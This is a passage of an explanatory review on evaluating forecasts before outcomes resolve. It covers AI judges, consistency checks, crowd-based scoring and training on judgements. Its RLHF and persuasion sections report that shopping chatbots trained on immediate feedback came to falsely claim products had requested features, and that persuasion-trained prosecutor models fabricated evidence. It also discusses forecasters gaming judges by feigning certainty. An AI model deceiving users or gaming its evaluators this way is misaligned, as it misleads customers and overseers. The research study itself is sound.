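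The students also had the Court's own reasoning in front of them, so they were comparing the AI's work with a model answer rather than predicting the ruling themselves. In one respect, this makes it more striking that they gave wrong predictions almost the same marks as right ones. But Raina and colleagues had asked how comprehensive each step was, and a thorough argument can still reach the wrong conclusion. A judge who had to predict the ruling might have paid attention to different things.

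One case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners in Turkey. The Court accepted that the restrictions were proportionate, partly because prison staff couldn't reasonably check large amounts of copied material for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point and relied on a lower court's finding that a higher court had overturned. A reader with only the AI's assessment would have had trouble noticing the omission, because it introduced no false statement.

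Better instructions improved GPT-5.4's reasoning but not its predictions. When Raina and colleagues gave the model an expert's step-by-step description of the legal test, the students' average rating rose from 3.95 to 4.45, while accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%, so GPT-5.4 showed almost no ability to distinguish violations from non-violations. Roughly half the cases were also old enough that the rulings might have been in its training data, which makes its accuracy even less impressive.

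### A case where people predicted better

People did better than an AI model in one comparison of scientific forecasts. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. It includes yes-or-no questions about whether someone will achieve a given result by a certain date, multiple-choice questions about which method will work, and questions about when the result will appear.

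For 100 results in AI research, people and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, received the same packets of earlier evidence. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions and 67.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 52.5% and 40.0% for GPT-4o. They also predicted dates more accurately.

Many of the results had already appeared when the participants answered, so this was not quite a test of foresight either. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but people who follow AI can forget a particular paper and still know how the field has developed since GPT-4o's training data ended. That knowledge would help with questions about which methods succeeded and how quickly.

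GPT-4o is also far out of date, so its defeat is weak evidence about current systems. The table shows how newer models did on questions about results published after their training data ended. These questions covered all the sciences and came without evidence packets, so the newer models' rows are not directly comparable with the first two.

| Who answered | Questions | Yes or no (chance is 50%) | Multiple choice (chance is 25%) |
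|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 AI results, with evidence | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 AI results, with evidence | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All fields, without evidence | 52.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | All fields, without evidence | 49.1% | 79.2% |

The newer models did at least as well as the people on multiple-choice questions, but still did no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Searching for earlier evidence didn't clearly help with results that appeared after the models' training data ended. On those results, GPT-5.4 scored 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58% on a smaller set of questions.

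The yes-or-no scores may depend as much on the questions as on the models. To create questions with the answer "no", Wu and colleagues took a real result and had a language model alter a detail. One altered question added that an effect would hold for particles smaller than 2 nanometres, which the original abstract doesn't mention but which could still be true. When GPT-5.4 could search the whole web, including the published results, it still got only 60% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 96% of the multiple-choice questions. The yes-or-no questions are therefore a poor measure of forecasting ability.

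All six models tended to predict that results would appear later than they did, by a median of 26 months for GPT-4o and 6.5 months for GPT-5.4. If AI judges share this tendency, a panel of them will favour forecasts that predict results too late.

### AI judges compared with human judges

CUSP also has open-ended questions, in which a model proposes a way to solve a scientific problem. An AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini with web search, scores the answers from 0 to 10. To check the judge, three researchers marked 60 answers using the same instructions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the AI judge's, which were 0.26 points higher on average.

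Raina and colleagues found a similar level of agreement in the court study. Ratings from three AI judges, each from a different company, had correlations of between 0.16 and 0.33 with the law students' average ratings. The AI judges agreed with one another more than the students did, scoring 0.41 against 0.09 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The students' score is low partly because almost all their ratings were high, and 87% of their ratings were within a point of each other.

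These figures show that AI judges are not a low-cost equivalent of human judges, but they do not show which group is better at recognising correct predictions.

Judging proposals by how good they look can also mislead, because in CUSP the proposals became much more impressive but only a little more accurate as forecasts of what scientists would do. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the AI judge's average score rose from 2.9 to 6.2 for specificity and from 2.4 to 4.9 for novelty, but only from 2.2 to 3.3 for how well the proposals matched the method researchers actually used. A poor match doesn't prove that a proposal was bad, since a different method might have worked too.

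### When judges know enough to be useful

A judge can identify the better of two systems with only some foresight, as long as the judge's errors don't correlate with those of the worse system. The two better investors probably met both conditions. The managers' errors, however, correlated with those of the worse models, at least for the overall ranking. The reviewers of research ideas had a similar problem, because their errors favoured one source over the other.

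A tester can check a judge's foresight before relying on it by having the judge compare pairs of forecasts or projects whose outcomes the tester knows but the judge does not. To have an 80% chance of showing that a judge does better than a coin flip, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 50 independent comparisons if the judge is right 67% of the time, like the best investor, and about 430 if the judge is right 56% of the time, like the managers. The managers made 870 comparisons, but these involved only 30 projects and so were far from independent, which is why their 56% could still have been due to chance.

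Beating a coin flip is also too low a standard when one answer is much more common than the other, as in the court cases. A fair test compares accuracy with that of the best simple rule available, such as always predicting a violation.

Shared errors need a separate check, because a judge can pass a test of foresight and still favour one kind of forecaster. The tester could check, on resolved questions where two systems disagreed, whether the judge prefers one system more often than its record justifies. Si and colleagues' reviewers would have failed such a test on AI and human ideas, but establishing this took 43 researchers several thousand hours of work.

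It is hard to test how well experts judge long-range forecasts. For a forecast that respiratory infections will halve by 2040, the closest test material would be public-health targets set decades ago. Experts who know enough to judge whether those targets would be met probably also remember the outcomes. Non-experts may not remember, but testing them would provide little evidence about experts.

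## What happens when AI systems are trained on judgements made before the outcome

A test on resolved questions can show that a judge's ratings track accuracy, but only for the kind of forecasts in the test. If a developer then trains an AI system to score well with that judge, training changes the system's forecasts, and the ratings may stop tracking accuracy. For example, a language model trained on ratings like those in the ACE tournament could learn to write the long rationales that judges favoured, without forecasting more accurately.

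Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it, and this applies to judges' ratings when an AI system is trained on them. How much less reliable the ratings become depends on whether it is easier to improve the forecasts or to improve how they look. If a system already predicts about as well as the best people, it is easier to make its rationales more convincing than to make its forecasts more accurate.

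### Feedback before and after the consequences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the first model, over many rounds, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

People usually judge an answer right after reading it. If its value depends on what happens later, they have to predict that value. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on these judgements rewards a system for making people's predictions too optimistic. They distinguish foresight value, which is the utility the judge expects given beliefs that the system's answer can influence, from hindsight value, which is the utility expected after someone has simulated the outcome independently of that answer.

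The researchers compared the two kinds of feedback by training chatbots to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had a requirement and could choose one of three options or none. Every option had a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The customer had to ask the chatbot about the features, and the chatbot could see all of them except those the seller had left unspecified.

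An AI judge, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It consulted the chatbots of two rival shops, decided what to buy and gave a preference between their services. It gave this preference either right after the conversations (immediate feedback) or after learning whether its purchase met the requirement (hindsight feedback). Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 preferences for training in each task.

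They measured true utility separately. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. Two of the three available qualified, at $1,438 and $1,860, and buying the more expensive one would have scored 0.77. The third cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed it was 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 television.

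The table gives the final shopping results for Llama-2-7b, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is the usual training algorithm for RLHF, and DPO is a simpler one that learns from preferences without a reward model.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
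| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. The average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. Under hindsight feedback, both measures rose, though satisfaction ended much lower than under immediate feedback. For the restaurant and course chatbots too, immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

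### The same comparison with human customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use shopping chatbots built on Llama-3-8b. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The immediate-feedback chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23% for the hindsight chatbot.

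Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly among those who used the chatbot trained on judgements made before the outcome (p = 0.47). The judges came from the same pool and answered the same question, so the difference suggests that how developers train a system can make ratings of it uninformative.

The study had 200 participants, but its evidence is narrow because it covered only ten shopping scenarios and used chatbot replies written in advance. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and an AI judge supplied all the training feedback. That judge agreed with the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, which is encouraging, though ten is a small sample.

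Hindsight feedback also did not always reveal what the chatbot had left out. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models qualified, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, found it suitable, and never learned about the cheaper one.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined the claims made by the chatbots trained on immediate feedback. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 85%. Its answers to direct multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell these cases apart, but its claims to customers depended on the facts much less than before.

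### A dispute about missing information

An earlier experiment used human judges and questions with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers. Human judges had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After the model was trained, the share of its answers that judges approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but the answers were barely more accurate. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

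Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. The reward model was not given the stories, and the model in training was given passages cut so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback creates some incentive to mislead.

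These are good reasons to doubt that the original result applies to ordinary RLHF. But the flawed version may be the closer comparison for forecasting, since neither the forecaster nor the judge can look up the answer. The resemblance is only partial, because a forecaster usually has some relevant evidence. Without the full stories, the newer model learned very little in training, but it did not become less accurate.

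### When the reward is persuasion

A developer could also reward a system for changing the judge's mind. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did this with small models acting as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. An AI judge played the juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's probability of convicting rose over three exchanges.

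When the juror started at 10%, training the smallest model increased the average rise in the juror's estimate from 49 points to 86. The juror therefore ended at 96% on average, which left little room for strong cases to persuade more than weak ones. Fabricated claims increased from about one per case to more than six. Later versions of the model were also worse at recognising these fabrications when asked, so not all of them were deliberate deception.

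Combining penalties for misleading tactics with guidance and honest examples gave a better balance between persuasion and honesty. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help on its own. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that training models to win sales, votes and engagement from simulated customers, voters and social media users also increased misrepresentation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on real people's belief changes in 56,283 conversations made AI systems more persuasive.

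Unlike the prosecutors, who had to argue for conviction, a forecaster can choose its own probability. A judge who thinks an event has a 10% chance can lower that estimate by at most 10 points but raise it by up to 90. A system rewarded for how far it shifts the estimate would therefore do best to predict that unlikely events will happen.

### What carries over to forecasting

None of these experiments trained a system on human judgements of probability forecasts, so applying them to forecasting takes some inference. The Brier score shows what the incentive would look like. Suppose a developer rewards a forecaster with the score that the judge expects it to get. If the judge's probability is fixed, the forecaster does best by reporting that probability, as derived earlier. But a rationale can change the judge's mind. A judge who comes to accept a forecast of p expects a score of

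p(1 − p),

which is 0.24 at 40%, 0.01 at 1% and zero at 0%. Lower is better, so the forecaster gains by making the judge certain, whatever the truth is. If the true chance is 40%, a forecast of 0% will really score 0.40 on average, compared with 0.24 for an honest one.

Simulating the outcome would remove this incentive, because the rationale cannot influence the simulator. But the forecaster would then do best to report the fraction of simulations in which the event happens. Hindsight feedback worked in the shopping task partly because the simulated hindsight was mostly right. The product's description already determined whether it was suitable, whereas the simulated fraction for respiratory infections in 2040 would be just another forecast, which the system would learn to imitate.

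Forecasting also differs from shopping advice because the system has no access to the outcome when it answers. This makes it less able to lie outright about the outcome, but it can still invent evidence or express false confidence. The shopping chatbots made false claims most often when they had no information about a feature, and a forecaster always lacks some of the facts.

The problem may already affect systems that nobody trained on judgements of forecasts. According to *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, the most successful approach in tournaments had been to combine an off-the-shelf model with tools for gathering evidence. Developers commonly train such models on people's preferences between ordinary answers. This training could affect how the models write rationales, even if their probabilities remain accurate.

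### Training on resolved outcomes

The alternative is to reward forecasters for their scores against real outcomes. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided waiting for new events by training a model, GLM-4.5-Air, on events that had happened since its release. The training set contained 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast most of them as of several dates, and could search only articles published by each date. Its reward was based on the Brier score, with small penalties for badly formatted answers.

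On 230 later events, the average Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2 because many questions had several possible answers. On a second test, the score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. Further experiments showed that the model had become better at both finding evidence and turning it into probabilities.

Other recent work supports this. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five scoring rules as rewards, and models trained with all five had better Brier scores than the original model on 965 new questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that waits for real events to resolve, and forecasts generally improved over eight days of training.

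Training on outcomes can also go wrong. GRPO, a popular algorithm, compares several answers to the same question and rewards those that beat the average. The standard version also divides each reward by the spread of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues show that this can change the probability the system learns to report. Suppose a yes-or-no event has a 10% chance and the system's forecasts cluster around 10%. Small differences between these forecasts change the score about nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread removes that difference, and by their formula the system then learns as if the true chance were about 1%. In their experiments, this step worsened the Brier score but hardly affected how often the top answer was right.

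Training for too long on the same outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). A developer who wants good forecasts about 2040 also has to hope that skill learned from forecasting weeks or months ahead carries over to forecasting decades ahead.

### A forecaster that improved by pleasing an AI judge

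Training on judgements can still improve accuracy. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting system using an AI judge that never saw outcomes, in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. The judge scored the system's searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probability updates and notes. Any stage of the work with a serious fault, such as a fabricated fact, received the lowest possible reward.

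The researchers tried this with a system that periodically condensed its research into a notebook and with a plain version that kept everything in one long record. The table shows Brier scores on questions that resolved after training.

| System | Test questions | Before training on the judge's scores | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | 229 from ForecastBench | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.176 |
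| Notebook | 126 from Polymarket | 0.162 | 0.147 | 0.160 |
| Plain | 229 from ForecastBench | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.179 |
| Plain | 126 from Polymarket | 0.221 | 0.238 | 0.162 |

The notebook system improved in all four comparisons, by small to large amounts. The plain system improved clearly with GRPO but not with PPO, although PPO was the better algorithm for the notebook system. This inconsistency across a few hundred questions suggests that luck affected the size of the gains. The main comparison also has no version trained on outcomes, so it can't show which reward works better.

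This may have gone better than training for satisfaction or persuasion because of the judge's task. The judge could compare the forecaster's claims with the search results and penalize fabrications, which Wei and colleagues' juror had rewarded. It also scored the forecaster's work in stages, which allowed more specific feedback in the notebook system.

Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes are a poor training reward because they are slow and noisy. In 150 forecasting attempts on 30 questions, they found that attempts with detectable reasoning errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as attempts without them. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. The result could equally mean that the errors they looked for had little effect on accuracy, which would be a reason not to use those errors as a training signal.

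They also prove that stage-by-stage scores can give the same training signal on average as outcomes, with less noise. The proof assumes that each score equals the true change in the forecaster's expected final reward. To supply such scores, a judge would need to know how much each piece of research had improved the forecast, and judges of difficult forecasts may lack that foresight.

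## Other ways to assess forecasts before the outcome

Some methods are easier for a judge than deciding which forecast is better. Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, for example, requires no foresight. If someone gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and anyone can see this before the first match.

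### Consistency checks

The World Cup example is adapted from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which proposes such checks for AI systems whose answers people can't verify. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the chance that an event would happen and, separately, for the chance that it wouldn't. In 11% of cases, the two answers added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering reduced these failures to 3%, but didn't make its answers more consistent when the researchers reworded a question. GPT-4 is now very old, but this result may still matter because it shows that fixing one kind of inconsistency need not fix the others.

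Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure an inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a presidential election and the Republicans 60% too. If the forecaster will trade at those prices, a bettor can sell them two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least 20 cents whatever happens. This is called arbitrage. (The researchers' own measure uses a market whose prices move as people trade, which makes the profit smaller.)

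The inconsistency also makes the forecasts less accurate. If either party wins, the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Lowering both forecasts to 50% would have improved the total to 0.50, and the forecaster could have done this without knowing anything about the election.

However, the improvement is small, and a consistent forecaster can do much worse than an inconsistent one. Suppose the Democrats win. An inconsistent forecaster who gave them 95% and the Republicans 15% has a total score of only 0.025. A consistent forecaster who gave each party 50% scores 0.50, and another who gave the Democrats 10% and the Republicans 90% scores 1.62.

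Consistency could still be a useful sign of accuracy if the two tend to occur together. Paleka and colleagues tested whether they do, using forecasters built on eight AI models from 2024, ten consistency checks and two sets of resolved questions. The table shows how strongly violations of these checks correlated with Brier scores. A positive number means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

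| Check | What it requires | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles | Does a forecaster who always says 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Two-step conditional | The same, with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Rewording | The same answer to the same question | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
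| Either event | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | Passes seven |

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. The forecaster fails the conditional check because the probability of both events should be 50% × 50%, or 25%, but the forecaster answers 50%. The two checks that correlated best with accuracy are among the three this forecaster fails. This makes sense because a check that anyone can pass without knowledge is unlikely to reveal much.

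These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, so the best of them probably owe something to luck. They also partly reflect general ability. Error rates on a standard exam for language models, which has nothing to do with forecasting, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined checks. (A second way of measuring violations did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

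Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran a more thorough test with 15 models. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked every model 14 overlapping questions about the stock's next daily return and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from the answers. The models' ranking by this measure of consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with their ranking by Brier score.

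Andrews and Sarkar could also distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by consistency, but only 32 by accuracy, partly because luck in the outcomes doesn't affect consistency. This makes the method attractive for comparing systems. However, the 15 models ranged from almost perfectly consistent to very inconsistent, and a high correlation between consistency and accuracy across that range doesn't show that the more consistent of two good systems is the more accurate one. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

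The results depended heavily on the prompt. Adding irrelevant details could make a model's forecasts ten times as inconsistent, so a fair comparison of two systems requires identical prompts. Even then, the ranking might not hold for other prompts. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that forecasts can be perfectly consistent across any number of questions and still be unrealistic, as when a forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

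Simple consistency checks may already be too easy for good systems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers could reliably handle events that exclude or contain one another. Training a system to pass the checks may also not improve its accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular inconsistencies, the forecasts passed those checks more often but did not reliably become more accurate. Training on real outcomes seems more promising, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which such training reduced arbitrage violations.

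For long-range forecasts, these checks are better at exposing bad forecasts than at identifying good ones. A judge could ask FutureSearch's system for the chance that respiratory infections will halve at some point before 2035, and for the chance that they will do so before 2040. If it gave 9% and 7%, at least one forecast would be wrong, but if it gave 4% and 7%, the judge would learn very little about whether 7% is right.

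### Agreement with other forecasters

An evaluator can also score a forecast by its distance from other people's forecasts. In the simplest version, the penalty is (p − c)², where p is the forecast and c is the probability given by a crowd. This is the Brier score with the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome, so the evaluator can compute it as soon as the crowd has answered.

Closeness to the crowd is a surprisingly good measure of human forecasters' skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) compared many ways of finding skilled forecasters, using 515 participants in the ACE tournament. The study randomly split each person's questions in half and checked how well each measure on one half predicted accuracy on the other. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 between the halves. Closeness to the crowd reached 0.60, the highest of any measure that didn't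 use outcomes. Intelligence tests reached 0.27, tests of political knowledge reached about 0.10, and people's ratings of their own expertise had no predictive value.

The reason is that a crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members. If t is again the best available probability, then

(p − c)² = (p − t)² + (c − t)² − 2(p − t)(c − t).

The evaluator wants to know (p − t)², the forecaster's own error. The crowd's error, (c − t)², is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The last term distorts the ranking by lowering the penalty for forecasters who are wrong in the same direction as the crowd.

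Suppose the best available probability is 10% and the crowd says 30%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the crowd's forecast, a forecaster who says 60% gets 0.09, one who says 10% gets 0.04, and one who says 28% gets 0.0004. The method correctly ranks the 60% forecast last, but it puts the 10% forecast, the best of the three, well behind the 28% forecast. A system that is right where the crowd is wrong is always penalized this way, and the penalty grows with how much it knows that the crowd doesn't. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a consistent result from an experiment with 175 forecasters, where agreement was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones.

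A crowd's average can also count the same information many times. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, of whom 19 give the same forecast because they rely on the same information, while the last has different information. If the 19 say 30% and the other says 60%, the average is 31.5%. The dissenter's penalty is then 361 times each of the others', even though the dissenter may be adding the most useful information.

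The 515 forecasters were trying to be accurate, and nobody rewarded them for agreeing with the crowd. An AI system trained to agree with the crowd would learn to predict the crowd's forecast, which it could often look up if it had internet access.

In some methods, forecasters predict their peers' answers. In reciprocal scoring, they are scored by how close they get to the consensus of a separate group, often one with a good record. This gives them a reason to think carefully about questions that nobody will resolve for decades. But a forecaster who has noticed something that the group will miss can expect a better score by leaving it out.

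Another method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, can give credit to a minority. People give their own answer and estimate how others will answer, and the method favours the answer that is more common than they expected. Suppose 65% of a group think that a bill will pass and 35% think it won't, but on average they expected only 20% to say that it won't. "No" is surprisingly popular. This could be because some people know that the bill is in trouble and that most others haven't heard. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the method has improved accuracy on questions where the obvious answer is wrong. But it depends on some people having the relevant knowledge and realising that it is rare, so using twenty copies of one AI model would not help much.

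### How bot builders check their work

People who build forecasting bots face the same problem when they want to know whether a change helped. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders who had won prizes in recent AI forecasting tournaments for their paper *Programming Prescience*. Most judged their bots by reading the output. Those with forecasting experience sometimes made their own forecasts and compared them with the bot's, while others looked at prediction markets or the combined forecast of a human community.

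One builder mainly checked forecasts that were far from the community's, asking, "Is my bot being very smart or very dumb?" This builder used disagreement to choose which forecasts to check, without counting it against the bot. The builder still has to judge whether the bot is right, which is harder if the bot is the better forecaster. Some builders thought human forecasts were becoming less useful as a reference as models improved. One called them limiting for anyone who hopes to beat the community, and another said AI-generated forecasts had made the community's predictions unreliable for testing.

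A bot's most valuable forecasts may look strange at first. One of the most successful builders described a bot forecasting how many cities a website would list. The bot counted 29 dots on a map, found that the page's author had changed jobs around the time the site stopped being updated, and gave a 90% probability that the number would stay at 29. A judge who saw only the probability might have thought the forecast overconfident. The research behind the forecast was easy to check, but a builder has to read such research first, and one bot produced 10 megabytes of logs per forecast.

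Few bot builders ran systematic tests on past questions. One builder who did so estimated that a rigorous test cost about $100, and found the results noisy even with 30 to 100 questions. Another used 17 questions and called the results "incredibly noisy." A third tried out a bot on the question of whether humans will go extinct by 2100, because the news rarely changes the answer much. Such a question can show whether a bot's forecasts are stable but not whether they are accurate.

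### Short-term questions as a stand-in

If a forecast about 2040 can't be scored, an evaluator can score the same system on questions that resolve within months. These scores depend on real outcomes, so confident or attractive reasoning doesn't raise them by itself. But they measure short-term forecasting, and the results carry over to long-term forecasting only if the same skills help with both and the errors that matter over decades are large enough to show up within months.

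The second condition can easily fail, because a habit of expecting things to stay as they are can barely affect short-term scores but make long-term scores much worse. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any three-month period, and a forecaster always says 0%. On three-month questions, this forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.02, compared with 0.0196 for a perfect forecaster. Almost no tournament could detect the difference. Over 14 years, if the chance stays the same, the event has about a 68% chance of happening. If the forecaster still says 0%, the expected score is 0.68, compared with 0.22 for the perfect forecaster.

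Some evidence suggests that people's forecasting skill carries over from short-term to long-term questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, the correlation between short-term and long-term performance was 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen. If these measures roughly follow bell curves, the better of two experts at short range would also be the better one at long range about two times in three. Skill carried over less well between subjects. The correlations between questions inside and outside an expert's specialty were 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. An evaluator should therefore probably test forecasters on questions that match the target questions in subject as well as time span.

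It is unknown whether the same is true of AI systems. A system might do well on short-term questions because it searches the latest news quickly and thoroughly, which would help much less with questions about 2040. Short-term scores also can't settle a disagreement between forecasters who score equally well, such as the superforecasters and specialists in the persuasion tournament.

The short-term scores themselves can mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al.) describes several ways this happens, beyond the deductions from the scoring date discussed earlier. A search engine restricted to pages from before 2020 still returned results about US politics for "jan 6", a date with no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date, and the engine's relevance ranking reflects present-day information. Many test questions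 also come from forecasting platforms, so a system that seems to match human forecasters may have copied their forecasts.

Contests can reward gambling too. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that two candidates are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler picks a winner and answers as if that result were 90% likely. The gambler is equally likely to score 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.41. The gambler is a worse forecaster but will beat the honest one half the time. If two gamblers back different candidates, one of them is certain to beat the honest forecaster.

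The choice of questions also matters. Platforms tend to cover topics that competitive forecasters enjoy, and tests tend to use questions that resolve soon. Questions generated from news articles can be very odd, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues saw little evidence that skill on existing benchmarks generalises. AI systems have since done well in live tournaments, which avoid most of the leaks but also use short-term questions.

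### Testing AI judges before relying on them

Evaluators who can't wait for outcomes often ask AI judges to score the reasoning instead. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) presents a set of tests for deciding which conclusions from such scores are stable enough to publish. In the study, four AI models made simulated trades based on an hour of price data and explained each decision. Three AI judges then scored 1,000 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as the handling of uncertainty.

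The researchers decided in advance to publish a result only if the judges' agreement reached 0.4 on weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. If agreement fell below 0.2, they would publish no ranking at all. Overall agreement was high, at 0.72. But agreement was only 0.20 on whether the rationale respected limits on things like cash and borrowing, so they withheld conclusions about that quality.

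The researchers also removed each judge in turn to see whether the ranking of the four models changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first every time, even without the Claude judge. The order of the other three depended on which judges were used, and a fourth judge from another company found no real difference between two of them. They therefore did not rank the models below first place.

A further test added 50 long, confident rationales that were wrong and 50 very short ones that were correct. The wrong ones averaged 1.44, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary rationales, so confident writing didn't fool the judges. But the short, correct ones averaged only 1.54, barely more than the wrong ones, so the judges were clearly not measuring correctness alone.

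The researchers attribute this mainly to a penalty for rationales under about 60 words, but length can't be the whole explanation. Gemini's ordinary rationales were that short 84% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5's, yet the two models' average scores were almost identical. The short, correct rationales the researchers added must have lacked something else the judges wanted.

The ranking also depended on the wording of the instructions. The researchers rewrote the standard for respecting limits so that a top score required explicit arithmetic, then had one judge rescore 120 rationales. Qwen3 replaced Claude in first place on that quality.

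These tests can show that an AI judge is unreliable, but passing them doesn't show that its scores correlate with returns. Three judges can agree because they all make the same mistake. Chang and colleagues don't claim to measure investment skill. They also argue that human experts can't serve as the standard, because experts don't know the returns either and may be swayed by a polished memo. The Explanation Quality Markers avoided part of this problem because past outcomes determined how much weight each feature of a rationale received.

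### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Each system has a reason to point out the other's errors, as well as omissions that a judge reading only one rationale may never notice. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an informed opponent can challenge it.

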